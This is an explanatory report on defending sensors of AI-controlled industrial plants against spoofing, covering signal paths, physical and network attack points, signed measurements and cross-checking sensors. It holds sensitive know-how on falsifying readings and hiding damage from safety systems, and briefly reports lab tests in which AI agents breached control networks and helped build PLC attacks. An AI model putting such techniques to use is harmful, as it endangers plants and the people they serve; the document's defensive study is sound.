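# Protecting the sensors of AI-controlled industrial plants from spoofing: signed measurements and agreement among independent sensors

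## How a plant's AI controller depends on its sensors

An industrial control system keeps a physical process, such as a distillation column or a waterworks, within set limits. Sensors measure the process, a controller compares the measurements with target values, and actuators such as valves and pumps carry out the corrections. These measurements are the controller's only information about the process, so a controller that is working correctly will still make the wrong adjustment if a level reading is wrong. In a spoofing attack, an attacker makes the controller receive a plausible but false measurement, and the controller's response, carried out by the valves and pumps, causes the damage.

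Engineers have two main defences against spoofing. They can attach a cryptographic proof of origin to each measurement as early as possible, so that nobody can alter or forge it after that point without detection. They can also measure the same quantity with sensors that work on different physical principles, and let the controller act only when these agree. Both defences matter more as plants hand decisions to machine-learning software, which often takes in more readings than a conventional controller and responds less predictably to unusual readings.

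### From the liquid to the valve

One of the simplest plants is a water tank with a motorised valve on the inlet, a pump on the outlet and a level sensor. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020) uses such a tank, the first stage of a water-treatment testbed, to explain the security of cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are computers coupled to physical processes. Suppose a tank like this is 5 m tall, with a cross-section of 10 m² and a target level of 3 m.

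Three metres of water press on the tank floor with about 29 kilopascals. A transducer there, a thin diaphragm with strain-sensitive resistors on it, turns that pressure into a few millivolts. An amplifier converts this signal to a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, the usual industrial range, in which 4 stands for an empty tank and 20 for a full one. Three metres gives 13.6 milliamperes. The current travels along a pair of wires to an input card in a cabinet, where a converter turns it into a whole number. A 12-bit converter covering 0 to 20 milliamperes has 4,096 steps, each worth about 1.5 mm of water. Many modern instruments also contain their own converter. They digitise the signal, correct it for temperature and turn it back into a current, so the signal changes between analogue and digital form three times before it reaches the controller.

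The number goes from the input card to the controller's memory over a network or the cabinet's internal wiring. The control program rescales it to metres, subtracts it from the target and computes a valve opening, which an output card turns back into a current that drives the valve. The stored figure of 3.00 m looks the same whether water, a faulty amplifier or an intruder on the network produced it. Ahmed and Zhou likewise point out that nothing assures the integrity of the analogue inputs without authentication.

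### The control cycle and the safety system

The usual controller for such a loop is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, computes and sets its outputs, over and over. The fixed interval in which it does this once is the control cycle, and its length follows from how fast the process can change. For the tank, a mass balance gives the speed:

dh/dt = (Q_in − Q_out) / A

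Here h is the level, Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out, and A is the cross-section. If the inflow exceeds the outflow by 20 litres a second, the level rises by 2 mm a second, so a one-second cycle is ample. Chemical processes typically run on cycles from a tenth of a second to a few seconds. Controllers for factory motion, such as robot axes and packaging machines, need cycles of about a millisecond, and the fastest need a quarter of a millisecond or less. Protection relays in power substations, which open a circuit breaker when they detect a short circuit, commonly take 4,000 samples a second on a 50-hertz grid and must decide within about 20 milliseconds. A cryptographic check that takes five milliseconds is therefore fast enough for the tank but too slow for a robot axis.

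The hardware is also a constraint. Ahmed and Zhou describe field devices that have little memory and processing power and that plants expect to keep for 15 to 20 years.

A safety instrumented system backs up the controller. It has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, and it shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the main controller is doing. In the tank, it could be a float switch at 4.5 m that closes a second inlet valve. The two systems are kept separate because a single false reading would defeat both if they shared a level sensor. Attackers can still reach a separate safety system. In 2017, intruders used the TRITON malware against the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Ahmed and Zhou, they meant to reprogram controllers and cause physical damage, but the attack drove the controllers into a fail-safe state instead. Even a safe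 shutdown is expensive, since stopping and restarting a plant takes far more work than rebooting a server. Spurious trips, which are unnecessary shutdowns after false alarms, are therefore a serious drawback of any defence that is too sensitive.

### What machine learning does in a plant

Plants now use several kinds of learned software, all of which depend on sensor readings. A soft sensor is a model that uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate something hard to measure directly, such as a product's purity between laboratory samples. Camera inspection checks finished goods for defects. Set-point optimisation computes targets for conventional controllers, which adjust the valves to meet them. In direct control by reinforcement learning, a program that has learned by trial and error, usually on a simulator, sets the valves itself.

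The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Until 2022, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The plant had tried to automate the job with conventional methods and failed. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). Yokogawa (2022) announced that the algorithm had run the column autonomously for 35 consecutive days, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted it after a field test of almost a year.

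According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 conference talk by an ENEOS manager, the controller has been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems that the company traces to the model. In its first year, it handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, ENEOS let the controller operate the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) still active. Operators can switch it off at any time.

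Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that the controller works within 5% either side of the target level, and that the goal is to reach 2%. The plant's operator also uses image data to find defects in its rubber. All of this comes from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the conference coverage, so the performance figures call for some caution. The safeguards they describe would limit the effect of a false reading, but neither account mentions a trial with deliberately falsified readings. Four years of good results with working sensors don't show how the controller would perform with bad ones.

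### What one false reading does

A conventional controller on the tank keeps adjusting the valve until the reading equals the 3 m target. If an attacker makes the sensor read 1 m too low, the controller lets in water until the reading is back at 3 m, and the true level stays at 4 m. In general, a sensor that always reads b metres too low keeps the true level b metres above the target, so an error of 2 m brings the water to the rim. The operator's screen still shows 3.00 m.

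A frozen reading is worse. If the value sticks at 2.9 m, the controller computes a small shortfall in every cycle and keeps opening the valve, because the reading never rises. Once inflow exceeds outflow by 20 litres a second, the level climbs the 2 m from target to rim in about 17 minutes. The float switch at 4.5 m would stop the filling after 12.5 minutes. It would not catch the 1 m error, because a true level of 4 m is below the switch. That error may be harmless in a storage tank, but in a column like the one at Yokkaichi, where fluctuations in level affect product quality, a plant could run off target for a long time without reaching any safety limit.

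An engineer can work all this out on paper because the conventional loop has one input, one output and two or three tuning constants. A learned controller may compute several valve positions from many readings at once, using a function that cannot be described so simply. A false level reading can then disturb the steam supply as well as the inflow, and engineers need experiments to find out by how much. The false reading may also combine with the true ones in a way the physical process never produces, so the controller has to extrapolate beyond its training. The additional inputs could in principle help, since the other readings contradict the false one. But training in a simulator where every sensor reads correctly does not reward a controller for discounting a suspicious value.

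*On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS* (Panoff, Dutta and colleagues) surveys adversarial examples, which are small, deliberately chosen changes to an input that greatly alter a neural network's output. In the standard demonstration, slight changes to pixel values make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Most of the evidence comes from image and speech recognition, so it applies most directly to camera inspection. It is unclear how far it applies to a controller with a few dozen slowly changing inputs, and even less clear for FKDPP, which uses kernel functions (a way of comparing a new situation with stored ones) instead of a deep network.

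During the first 35 days at Yokkaichi, nervous operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa reports that they have since grown comfortable with it. That is a success for the project, but it makes a strange valve movement much less useful as a warning that a reading is wrong. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists drifting process models among the risks, and falsified readings in the plant's logs are another way this can happen, because they can distort the next version of the model.

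### Authentication and independent measurement

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver, holding the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. If an attacker changes even one digit of the level reading, the tags no longer match. With a 64-bit tag, each guess at the correct tag has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of success. MACs are quick to compute, but anyone who can check one can also make one, so a compromised controller that holds the key can forge the sensor's readings. A MAC alone also does not prevent replay, in which an attacker resends an old, correctly authenticated reading as if it were new. To prevent replay, the message must also carry a counter or a time stamp.

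A digital signature serves the same purpose with two keys. The sensor signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge a signature. A controller, an operator's display and an outside auditor can therefore all verify a reading without having to trust one another. Signatures require more computation and longer messages. For example, a common type takes 64 bytes to protect a level reading of two or four bytes. Ahmed and Zhou attribute the historical rarity of cryptographic protection in industrial systems to limited hardware and the computation required. Either method protects a reading only from the moment of signing, so the system will still authenticate a reading that was falsified before then.

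A sensor's modality, the physical principle by which it measures, affects what can mislead it. A pressure sensor on the floor of a water tank infers the level from the weight of the water, while a radar gauge in the roof times an echo from the surface. A change in the liquid's density misleads only the pressure sensor, and thick foam may mislead only the radar. Installing two identical pressure sensors guards against one of them breaking, but anything that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

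Sensor fusion combines several readings into one estimate of the plant's state. The simplest form is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate sensors. Fuller versions also use a model: the software uses the mass balance to predict the next level from the last level and the valve and pump commands, then blends this prediction with the measurements. Fusion is very good at reducing random noise, but by itself it is weak against an attacker. If one of two equally weighted sensors reads 1 m low, the average is 0.5 m low, so the error is smaller but the attack still succeeds. The software has to test whether the readings agree before it blends them.

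### What attackers have done so far

The most famous industrial attack, the Stuxnet computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant while replaying recorded normal readings to the operators. The worm sat in the control system, downstream of the sensors, so a message authentication code (MAC) whose key the controller held would have been little help. A display that checked fresh signatures from the sensors themselves could have exposed the replay.

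Recent attacks have also targeted controllers and displays. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with other US agencies, describes a campaign that has disrupted PLCs in water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The intruders altered the controllers' programs and the data on operators' screens. Their changes also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without alerting the operators.

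AI may make such intrusions easier. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published a test in which AI agents attacked unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (OT, or operational technology, means industrial control equipment), reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. Starting from a foothold at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies that figure to manipulating the equipment as well, so the time to physical movement is less certain than the time to entry. A month earlier, Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, covered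 a laboratory test by the security company Forescout in which Anthropic's model Claude helped develop attacks on PLCs of a kind that water utilities use, though significant hurdles remained without human guidance. Both tests concern breaking into control systems, and neither shows an AI spoofing a sensor.

Evidence for the spoofing of sensors themselves comes overwhelmingly from laboratories, and mostly from machines other than process plants. Ahmed and Zhou list six real attacks from 2000 to 2019, and mention falsified sensor data only for Stuxnet. They classify physical signal injection, such as using sound to crash a drone, as research. Panoff and colleagues' examples are also mostly academic demonstrations, on cars, voice assistants and medical devices. Their main exception is at sea, where investigators suspect that false or jammed GPS signals caused several ship collisions.

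## Listing the points where a reading can be falsified

An attacker can falsify the tank's level reading at seven points between the water and the control program, or replace the whole instrument. The effort required and the defence that would detect the change both vary greatly from point to point. Cryptography can't protect the reading until the converter has turned it into a number, so the analogue part of the path needs the closest examination.

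### The water and the transducer

The crudest way to falsify a reading is to change the conditions right at the sensor. If someone warms a thermometer's housing, the thermometer correctly measures the temperature at that spot, but the process is at a different temperature. This takes access to the site but no electronics. *Sensor Security* (Barua and Al Faruque, 2022) distinguishes two attacks on a room's pressure sensor. Switching the ventilation on or off changes the pressure in the whole room, and the sensor correctly reports the new value. Injecting a signal into the sensor's diaphragm makes the reading false without changing the pressure in the room. A signature would be valid in both cases. A second sensor elsewhere in the room would contradict the first only if the disturbance is local.

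A transducer cannot tell a genuine stimulus from a false one. Barua and Al Faruque write its output as

S = k · f(S_true + S_fake)

where f describes how the transducer responds and k is a constant. The true and false inputs add up before conversion, and the electronics downstream receive a single signal. With a moderate false input, an attacker can steer the reading to a chosen value. A very strong one saturates the sensor, which then sticks at the end of its range and is much easier to notice.

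Barua and Al Faruque list 15 notable attacks from 2013 to 2022. In one, sound shifted the readings of pressure sensors in a negative-pressure room, which hospitals use to keep germs from escaping. In another, infrared light caused an infusion pump to give an overdose. Most of the others concern cars, drones, phones and medical devices, and none concerns a transmitter in a process plant.

### Unintended inputs and what the system does with them

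*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the NDSS security conference of February 2026, brings these attacks into one framework. It sorts physical signals into seven kinds: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. A 7 by 7 matrix has one cell for each conversion of one kind into another. A sensor is vulnerable if some chain of conversions turns a signal the attacker can send into an electrical signal that becomes part of the measurement. In a known attack on microphones, laser light heats part of the device, the heat causes movement, and the movement produces a voltage, which the microphone records as sound even though there was none.

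The framework has two basic mechanisms. An out-of-range attack uses the kind of signal that the sensor is built for, but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound on a microphone. A cross-field attack uses a different kind of signal, such as the laser. One attack can involve both. For example, radio waves may enter through a wire that acts as an aerial (cross-field) and then reach an amplifier as an electrical signal at a much higher frequency than the amplifier was designed for (out-of-range).

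The matrix also has cells with no known attack. Many components drift with temperature, but Xiao and colleagues know of no attack that uses heat as the unintended signal, because heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to change. Standard product tests are little help in finding such weaknesses, because they mostly check accuracy with the intended kind of signal, and tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequency ranges.

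A false reading does not always harm the system that receives it. Xiao and colleagues examine how feedback control, sensor fusion and AI perception could limit the damage, and conclude that each helps but none is a complete defence.

Feedback control tolerates rapid jitter in a reading because a tank's level cannot change that fast. Feedback also makes readings partly predictable, so software can compare each one with what the last valve movement should have produced. But the controller responds to a steady error as if it were a real change in level, as it did when the tank's sensor read 1 m too low. The problem is worse when a sensor measures a rate of change, because the errors accumulate. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a gyroscope. The nearest equivalent in a plant would be software that estimates the tank's level from its flow meters. If one meter is wrong by a litre a second,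 the estimate drifts by 36 cm an hour.

Combining readings from several sensors, known as sensor fusion, allows cross-checks as long as some of the sensors are unaffected. But researchers working on vehicles and orientation sensors have taken control of the combined estimate by attacking the sensor that dominated it. Neural networks that interpret images, sound or laser scans ignore a good deal of noise, and the relation between their input and output is obscure, which makes it hard for an attacker to produce a chosen result. Attackers can, however, use software to search for signals that exploit the network's weaknesses, as with adversarial examples.

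### How interference shifts a temperature reading

An industrial thermometer often produces a very small voltage, which an amplifier enlarges. The sensor's wires and the copper tracks on its circuit board also pick up radio waves, which add a fast oscillation to the slow temperature signal. A perfectly linear amplifier would do no harm here, because the oscillation averages out to zero and a filter can remove it. Real transistors respond slightly non-linearly:

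output = a₁v + a₂v²

For an oscillation v = V cos(ωt), the first term averages to zero. The square is never negative, so the second term averages to a₂V²/2. Filters remove the fast part but pass this constant, because it is indistinguishable from a change in temperature. Doubling V quadruples the constant.

Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, used this effect, called rectification, against commercial equipment. From one to two metres away, they made an infant incubator heat its cabin to 38.5°C or cool it to 29°C without setting off the automatic temperature alarms. They also made a laboratory thermometer at 26°C read as high as 49°C or as low as 20°C, and a consumer temperature controller read up to 32.9°C too high. Some attempts were easy to notice, such as one that made a 3D printer display a temperature of zero and then report a disconnected part. Another raised the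 printer's reading by 10°C without triggering a warning. Tu and colleagues did not test a process plant, but plants use the same types of temperature sensor.

Shielding and filters reduce the effect, but Tu and colleagues found that they often do not block it completely. A metal case needs openings for switches, displays and ventilation. Some industrial thermometers have to be earthed, and earthing both the sensor and its shield can create a new path for interference. The usual filters work less well on thermocouples because the two wires are made of different metals. In a shielded test chamber, the readings of two thermocouples in different places shifted together, so adding a second sensor of the same type may not help.

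Monitoring the plant's network would not help either. *Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), points out that the value is already false when it first becomes a data packet. In Control Global's *ANALOG sensors can be hacked and OT network monitoring can’t detect it*, the engineer Joe Weiss gives the example of a true temperature of 75 degrees that appears as 70 or 80. Both are normal operating values, so neither looks suspicious.

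Anyone who can reach the wiring can also falsify the reading there. In the tank's current loop, each metre of water corresponds to 3.2 milliamperes, and nothing in the current shows where it came from.

### How a converter turns a fast signal into a slow one

A converter samples its input at fixed intervals and misses whatever happens in between. If someone photographs a clock every 59 seconds, its second hand seems to creep backwards by one second at a time. If they photograph it every 60 seconds, the hand seems to have stopped. In the same way, a signal that oscillates slightly faster than the converter samples comes out as a slow drift, and one that oscillates exactly as often as the converter samples comes out as a constant. Engineers call this aliasing. The apparent frequency is

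f_apparent = |f − k · f_s|

where f is the true frequency, f_s is the sampling rate and k is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

In 2016, Alexander Bolshev and Gabriel Gonzalez of the security company IOActive showed how aliasing could keep a safety system from detecting an attack. IOActive (2016) advertised their conference talk as showing how to hide a turbine's destruction, but the experiment described in SecurityWeek's *ADC Attacks Can Cause Damage in Industrial Environments* used a motor. An attacker who already controls the PLC sends the motor a signal that causes damaging vibration, while the safety system's converter reads a normal value.

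Of the five converter models that SecurityWeek names, two were easy to attack, two were harder, and the researchers thought the attack was probably impossible on the fifth. Each model needed its own signal, and finding these signals took several weeks. Converters usually have an anti-aliasing filter, which is meant to remove high-frequency signals before sampling. The filters in these tests did not stop the attack, though Gonzalez believed proper ones would. Signing the converter's output would only authenticate the false value, but a vibration sensor on the motor would give a conflicting reading.

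### From the converter to the controller's memory

Inside a digital instrument, a short data link called a bus carries the number from the converter to a processor. To change the number on the bus, an attacker would normally have to open the case or take over the processor's software. There is little evidence of such attacks, and the attacks on these links that Xiao and colleagues review pick up the data from outside without altering it. A signature made in the converter chip would protect the number on the bus, but the processor could sign a number that had already been changed.

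An attacker can alter readings on the plant's network without being near the plant. This is the case that MACs and signatures handle best.

Intruders who arrive over the network can also change the controllers themselves, as happened at a municipal heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024. According to SecurityWeek, the intruders sent commands over Modbus, a common industrial protocol, and replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked monitoring. They then made the controllers report that cold water was hot, so the system stopped heating the water and pumped it cold to people's homes. Dragos, the security company that investigated the malware, reports that the heating company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days in sub-zero weather. This is a rare documented case of false measurements causing harm outside a laboratory,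 and the attackers needed no knowledge of sensor physics. Signed temperature readings would have exposed the false values only if something other than the altered controllers had checked them.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) describes tampering with pressure values at a water facility, a tank gauge at an oil and gas company, and temperature and humidity levels in a grain-drying silo. The alert does not specify whether the intruders falsified readings or changed settings, and only falsified readings would count as spoofing.

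An attacker can still tamper with a reading in the controller's memory after it arrives intact. NSA (2026) warned in August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in several US sectors, including chemical processing. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University summarises the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, but the attackers were using tools that can read and write a controller's memory. In a separate campaign, which the FBI attributes to Iranian-affiliated actors, intruders at one victim loaded a program that kept some of the original logic but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. An attacker with that kind of access can discard a correctly signed reading after the controller has verified it.

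*Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) uses data from a water-treatment testbed to model a subtler variant, split-view deception. The controller receives a false value while the historian, the plant's database of past readings, stores a normal-looking one, so engineers who consult the historian see nothing wrong. If the controller and the historian each checked the sensor's own signature, the attacker could no longer give them different values for the same moment.

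### Counterfeit and swapped instruments

An attacker can avoid tampering with the signal path by supplying a different instrument. Yokogawa's *Caution* (2026) warns that unauthorised suppliers are selling fake transmitters, controllers and batteries under its name, and INCIBE dates an earlier warning from the company to 2014. Control Global's *Yokogawa announcement warns of counterfeit transmitters* reports that a few North American customers had bought fake pressure transmitters. Yokogawa called them "nearly indistinguishable" from the real ones, although some had "Tokto" for "Tokyo" on the nameplate. Their labels also falsely certified them for use in hazardous areas.

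INCIBE notes that the counterfeiters were probably after money, and none of these accounts describes a fake built to send false readings on purpose. Even so, another Control Global article argues that counterfeits could cause a common-cause failure, because many safety systems use the same transmitters as the ordinary controls. A batch of fakes could therefore make both wrong at once.

Signatures help against counterfeit instruments, which cannot produce them without a valid key. They help less against a genuine instrument that someone has miscalibrated or moved to another tank, because its key is still valid. The controller therefore also needs a trustworthy record of where each instrument belongs.

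### How practical the physical attacks are

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would attack a plant with sound or radio waves. Xiao and colleagues observe that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour success, and they rate published attacks by the knowledge required, the range, and the cost and size of the equipment. Radio attacks generally work only at short range, and several need equipment costing more than $10,000. The attacker also has to learn in advance which signals affect a particular device. Tu and colleagues assume that the attacker can at first watch the device's display or indicator lights to see whether the attack is working. Many plants have fences, steel enclosures and staff who would question a stranger carrying an antenna.

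*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) takes the opposite view, that attackers need only off-the-shelf equipment and no specialised knowledge. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as success. Disturbing a sensor is fairly easy and can happen by accident. Weiss recounts how the radar of a US Navy destroyer off the coast shut down the control systems of San Diego's power and water utilities. Holding a reading at a believable value for the 17 minutes it takes to overfill the tank is much harder, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it to a working process plant.

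Distance and fences also protect some plants better than others. Interference can travel along cables, and Xiao and colleagues list attacks of this kind that worked from more than 10 metres away. Many pumping stations have no staff on site, and contractors and employees are already inside the fence.

The strongest reason to doubt that attackers will target the analogue side is that they have easier options. An intruder who can alter a controller over the internet has little reason to interfere with a thermometer in person. But signing the readings makes network attacks harder, so analogue attacks become relatively more attractive. It makes sense to secure the network and controllers first, then protect the analogue side of the few measurements where one false reading could cause an accident.

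### Four attackers and two defences

Four types of attacker cover most of these cases:

- The network attacker can read, alter, block and replay messages between devices, but does not control the devices' software.
- The device-software attacker controls the code in an instrument or a controller, whether through malware or because the device arrived that way.
- The nearby attacker can aim a physical signal at a sensor or its wiring, or disturb the conditions around it, but cannot change any software.
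- The coordinated attacker uses any of these means on several sensors at once and keeps their readings consistent with each other.

*Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* (2025), a proposal for protecting industrial systems with fast-switching power electronics, similarly distinguishes between electromagnetic injection, compromised devices and rogue devices that pose as legitimate sensors. It has no separate category for coordinated spoofing, the hardest case for any agreement rule. To hide an extra metre of water in the tank, a coordinated attacker would have to falsify the pressure and radar gauge readings and also remove 10 cubic metres of inflow from the flow readings.

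The table below assumes that the instrument signs each reading at the converter's output, that the controller checks the signature, and that a second sensor measures the same quantity by a different physical principle. In the first four rows, the reading is already false when the instrument signs it, so the controller's signature check passes. Detecting those attacks takes the second sensor or a direct test of the analogue circuit.

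| Attack point | What the attacker needs | Does the signature reveal it? | Does disagreement between sensors reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity at the sensor | Access to the site | No | Yes, if the disturbance does not affect the second sensor |
| Transducer | A suitable signal source nearby | No | Usually, because the second sensor responds to different signals |
| Analogue wiring and amplifier | A signal source nearby, or access to the wires | No | Yes, unless the interference reaches both sensors |
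| Converter | Control over a fast signal at its input | No | Yes, unless the same signal deceives both converters |
| Bus inside the device | An opened case or control of the device's software | Yes, unless the attacker can also use the signing key | Yes |
| Network | Access to the network | Yes, including replay if readings carry a counter or time stamp | Yes, unless the attacker alters both readings consistently |
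| Controller's memory | Control of the controller's software | Only if a separate device also checks it | Only if a separate device makes the comparison |
| Counterfeit or swapped instrument | Access to the supply chain or the site | Yes for a fake without a valid key; no for a miscalibrated original | Yes, unless both instruments are false in the same way |

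## Choosing where in the signal path to sign

A signature protects a reading only after it is signed, so the safest place to sign the tank's level is as close to the water as possible. This is also the most expensive place, because each sensor needs a new circuit and key, whereas a single gateway can sign for a whole cabinet of instruments.

The table lists a plant's four realistic options, in order from the control room back to the water. "Signing" here includes adding a MAC, because the question of where to do it is the same.

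| Signing point | What becomes protected | What stays exposed | Added hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Traffic beyond the gateway | The instrument, its wiring, the input card and any network or controller before the gateway | One device for many sensors |
| Input card | The path from the card to the controller and beyond, if the card signs every reading | The instrument and the cable to the cabinet | A security chip on each card and often a coprocessor in the controller |
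| Bus controller next to the converter | The instrument's software and memory, and everything after them | The transducer, amplifier and converter, and the short bus that follows | A cipher circuit and key in each instrument, and a digital output |
| Sensor chip that contains the converter | Everything after the converter | The transducer and the analogue circuit | A signing circuit on each sensor chip, and a digital output |

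The last two options need a digital output because a 4–20 milliampere loop cannot carry a tag. A transmitter that signs its reading and then converts it back to a current loses the signature.

### The gap between the sensor and the key

A sensor and the chip that signs its readings are usually separate parts connected by a wire. An attacker who replaces the signal on that wire gets a valid signature for a false reading. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (Lorenz, Thamsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem sensor-crypto separation, a term from a 2010 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Its example is a device that encrypts everything it sends to the cloud but cannot check whether its own input signal is genuine.

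The length of the gap depends on where the measurement is signed. If the tank's input card signs it, the gap includes the whole cable from the transmitter to the cabinet, which may be a hundred metres long. If the processor inside a digital transmitter signs it, the gap shrinks to a few centimetres of circuit board. If one chip contains both the converter and the signing circuit, only the analogue part of the gap remains.

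No signing point fully prevents a false reading from being signed. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that outside interference can shift the reading even when one chip holds the sensor, the converter and the processor. The analogue circuit may also be compromised from the start. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid small malicious circuits in the analogue parts of 14 sensors and could then falsify or disable their readings with an outside physical signal.

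### Gateways and input cards

A gateway connects one network to another, such as the control network to the company's offices or a cloud service. Signing there protects readings on their way to a historian or to an AI model that runs outside the control network. It usually doesn't protect the controller, which has already acted on a reading by the time the gateway receives it. In the attack on the heating company in Lviv, a signing gateway above the controllers would have put valid signatures on their false temperatures. Signing does help the controller when the gateway sits between it and remote sensors, for example at a distant reservoir, because it protects readings over the long link to the controller.

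Analog Devices' *Enabling a signal chain Trust Framework from point of creation* makes the same criticism of designs that secure data only during transmission. The argument is sound, though the company has an interest in it because it makes chips and is promoting an alternative in which sensors sign at the source.

In a conventional plant, the input card is the first device on the controller's side to hold the reading as a number. A card that signs every reading defeats spoofing by attackers on the network, and the plant can keep its existing sensors and cables. One card often serves eight or sixteen sensors, which spreads the cost.

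Some security hardware for input cards authenticates the card but not each measurement. Analog Devices' *ECDSA-Based Authentication Redefines the Secure Sensor Card* (2017) describes a security chip for the card and a coprocessor for the PLC. When the card powers up, the PLC checks its certificate and sends it a random 256-bit number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the coprocessor checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the PLC accepts all later measurements from that card. This keeps out counterfeit cards, but the individual readings carry no proof of origin, so anyone who can alter the traffic after start-up can change them freely.

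A buyer of signing hardware also depends on its maker. Bedrock Automation sold a control system with authentication keys built into every module, including the input and output modules. A later firmware version extended authentication and encryption to field devices, according to Control Design's *Bedrock Automation I/O network and field device authentication* (2017). The company ceased operations in 2023, according to an editor's note in New Equipment Digest's *Advanced Cyber Defense Controller* (2018). Coyle (2022), who blogs about chemical facility security, reported during the wind-down that Bedrock had made its certificates public and that its last software update had weaker protection for communications. In Coyle's view, both steps left the installed devices less secure, and no vendor would remain to fix any flaws researchers found. Because field equipment stays in service for so long,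 the risk of losing the vendor is a practical reason to prefer hardware that follows open standards and lets the plant control its own keys.

### Signing next to the converter with SensorGuard-RV

An attacker who controls a digital instrument's software can change a reading before the instrument signs it. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) therefore signs and checks readings in hardware, and uses software only to carry sealed packets from the signing hardware to the checking hardware. The prototype uses an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture, and a processor based on the open RISC-V design. Its sensor is an accelerometer, which measures motion, so the results are indirect evidence about process sensors.

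At start-up, trusted firmware sets the accelerometer's range and sampling rate. It then triggers a switch that works only once per start-up and gives a dedicated circuit exclusive control of the sensor until the next reset. The switch also blocks the sensor's replies to the processor's ordinary interface, so software that tries to read the sensor directly gets only zeros. Without exclusive control, an attacker could falsify readings by changing the sensor's settings. Doubling the range, for example, would halve every number the sensor outputs, and the dedicated circuit would authenticate the halved values.

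When software requests a reading, the dedicated circuit collects four bytes from the sensor and encrypts them with Ascon-128a, a cipher for small devices. The cipher also produces a 128-bit tag, which serves the same purpose as a MAC. Each encryption needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key:

nonce = E ‖ s

E is a 96-bit random number that the hardware draws when the dedicated circuit takes over the sensor, so it changes with every boot. The second part, s, is a 32-bit counter that increases with each reading, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The encrypting and decrypting circuits both hold E, so only the counter has to be sent with the data. A packet replayed after a restart fails the check because E has changed, and one replayed within the same session fails because its counter is no higher than the last one accepted.

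Software then copies the packet through ordinary memory and passes it to a new processor instruction. The instruction decrypts the reading, recomputes the tag and checks the counter. The processor writes the reading to a register, where programs can use it, only if both checks succeed. If the tag is wrong, the instruction returns zero along with a failure status. The program has to check this status, because zero can also be a genuine reading. A program that ignored the status would take every rejected reading to mean that the tank was empty and open the inlet valve.

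The whole sequence takes 51.9 microseconds, or 5,191 clock cycles. Fetching the four bytes from the sensor takes 4,901 of those cycles, moving the packet takes 255, and the two cipher engines take 30. Over 10,000 consecutive readings, the protected system was 5.3% faster than the same processor reading the sensor with ordinary software, probably because the dedicated circuit fetches data more efficiently. Noori and Shepherd did not test that circuit without encryption, so the comparison doesn't isolate the time the cipher adds.

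The other costs are larger:

- **Data:** a 4-byte reading becomes a 24-byte packet, made up of 4 bytes for the counter, 4 for the encrypted reading and 16 for the tag.
- **Logic:** the design grew by 161%, from 1,954 to 5,104 lookup tables, the basic building blocks of an FPGA. The two cipher engines make up about 95% of the added circuits.
- **Power:** the estimate for the whole system rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts. The figure comes from design software, and Noori and Shepherd did not measure the board.

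The extra 250 milliwatts would be a serious problem for many plant instruments. A two-wire transmitter draws all its power from its current loop, which supplies only 96 milliwatts at 4 milliamperes and 24 volts. A purpose-made chip generally needs much less power than an FPGA with the same logic, and a level gauge that reports once a second could leave the cipher idle nearly all the time. Even so, some existing types of instrument may not have enough power to sign at all.

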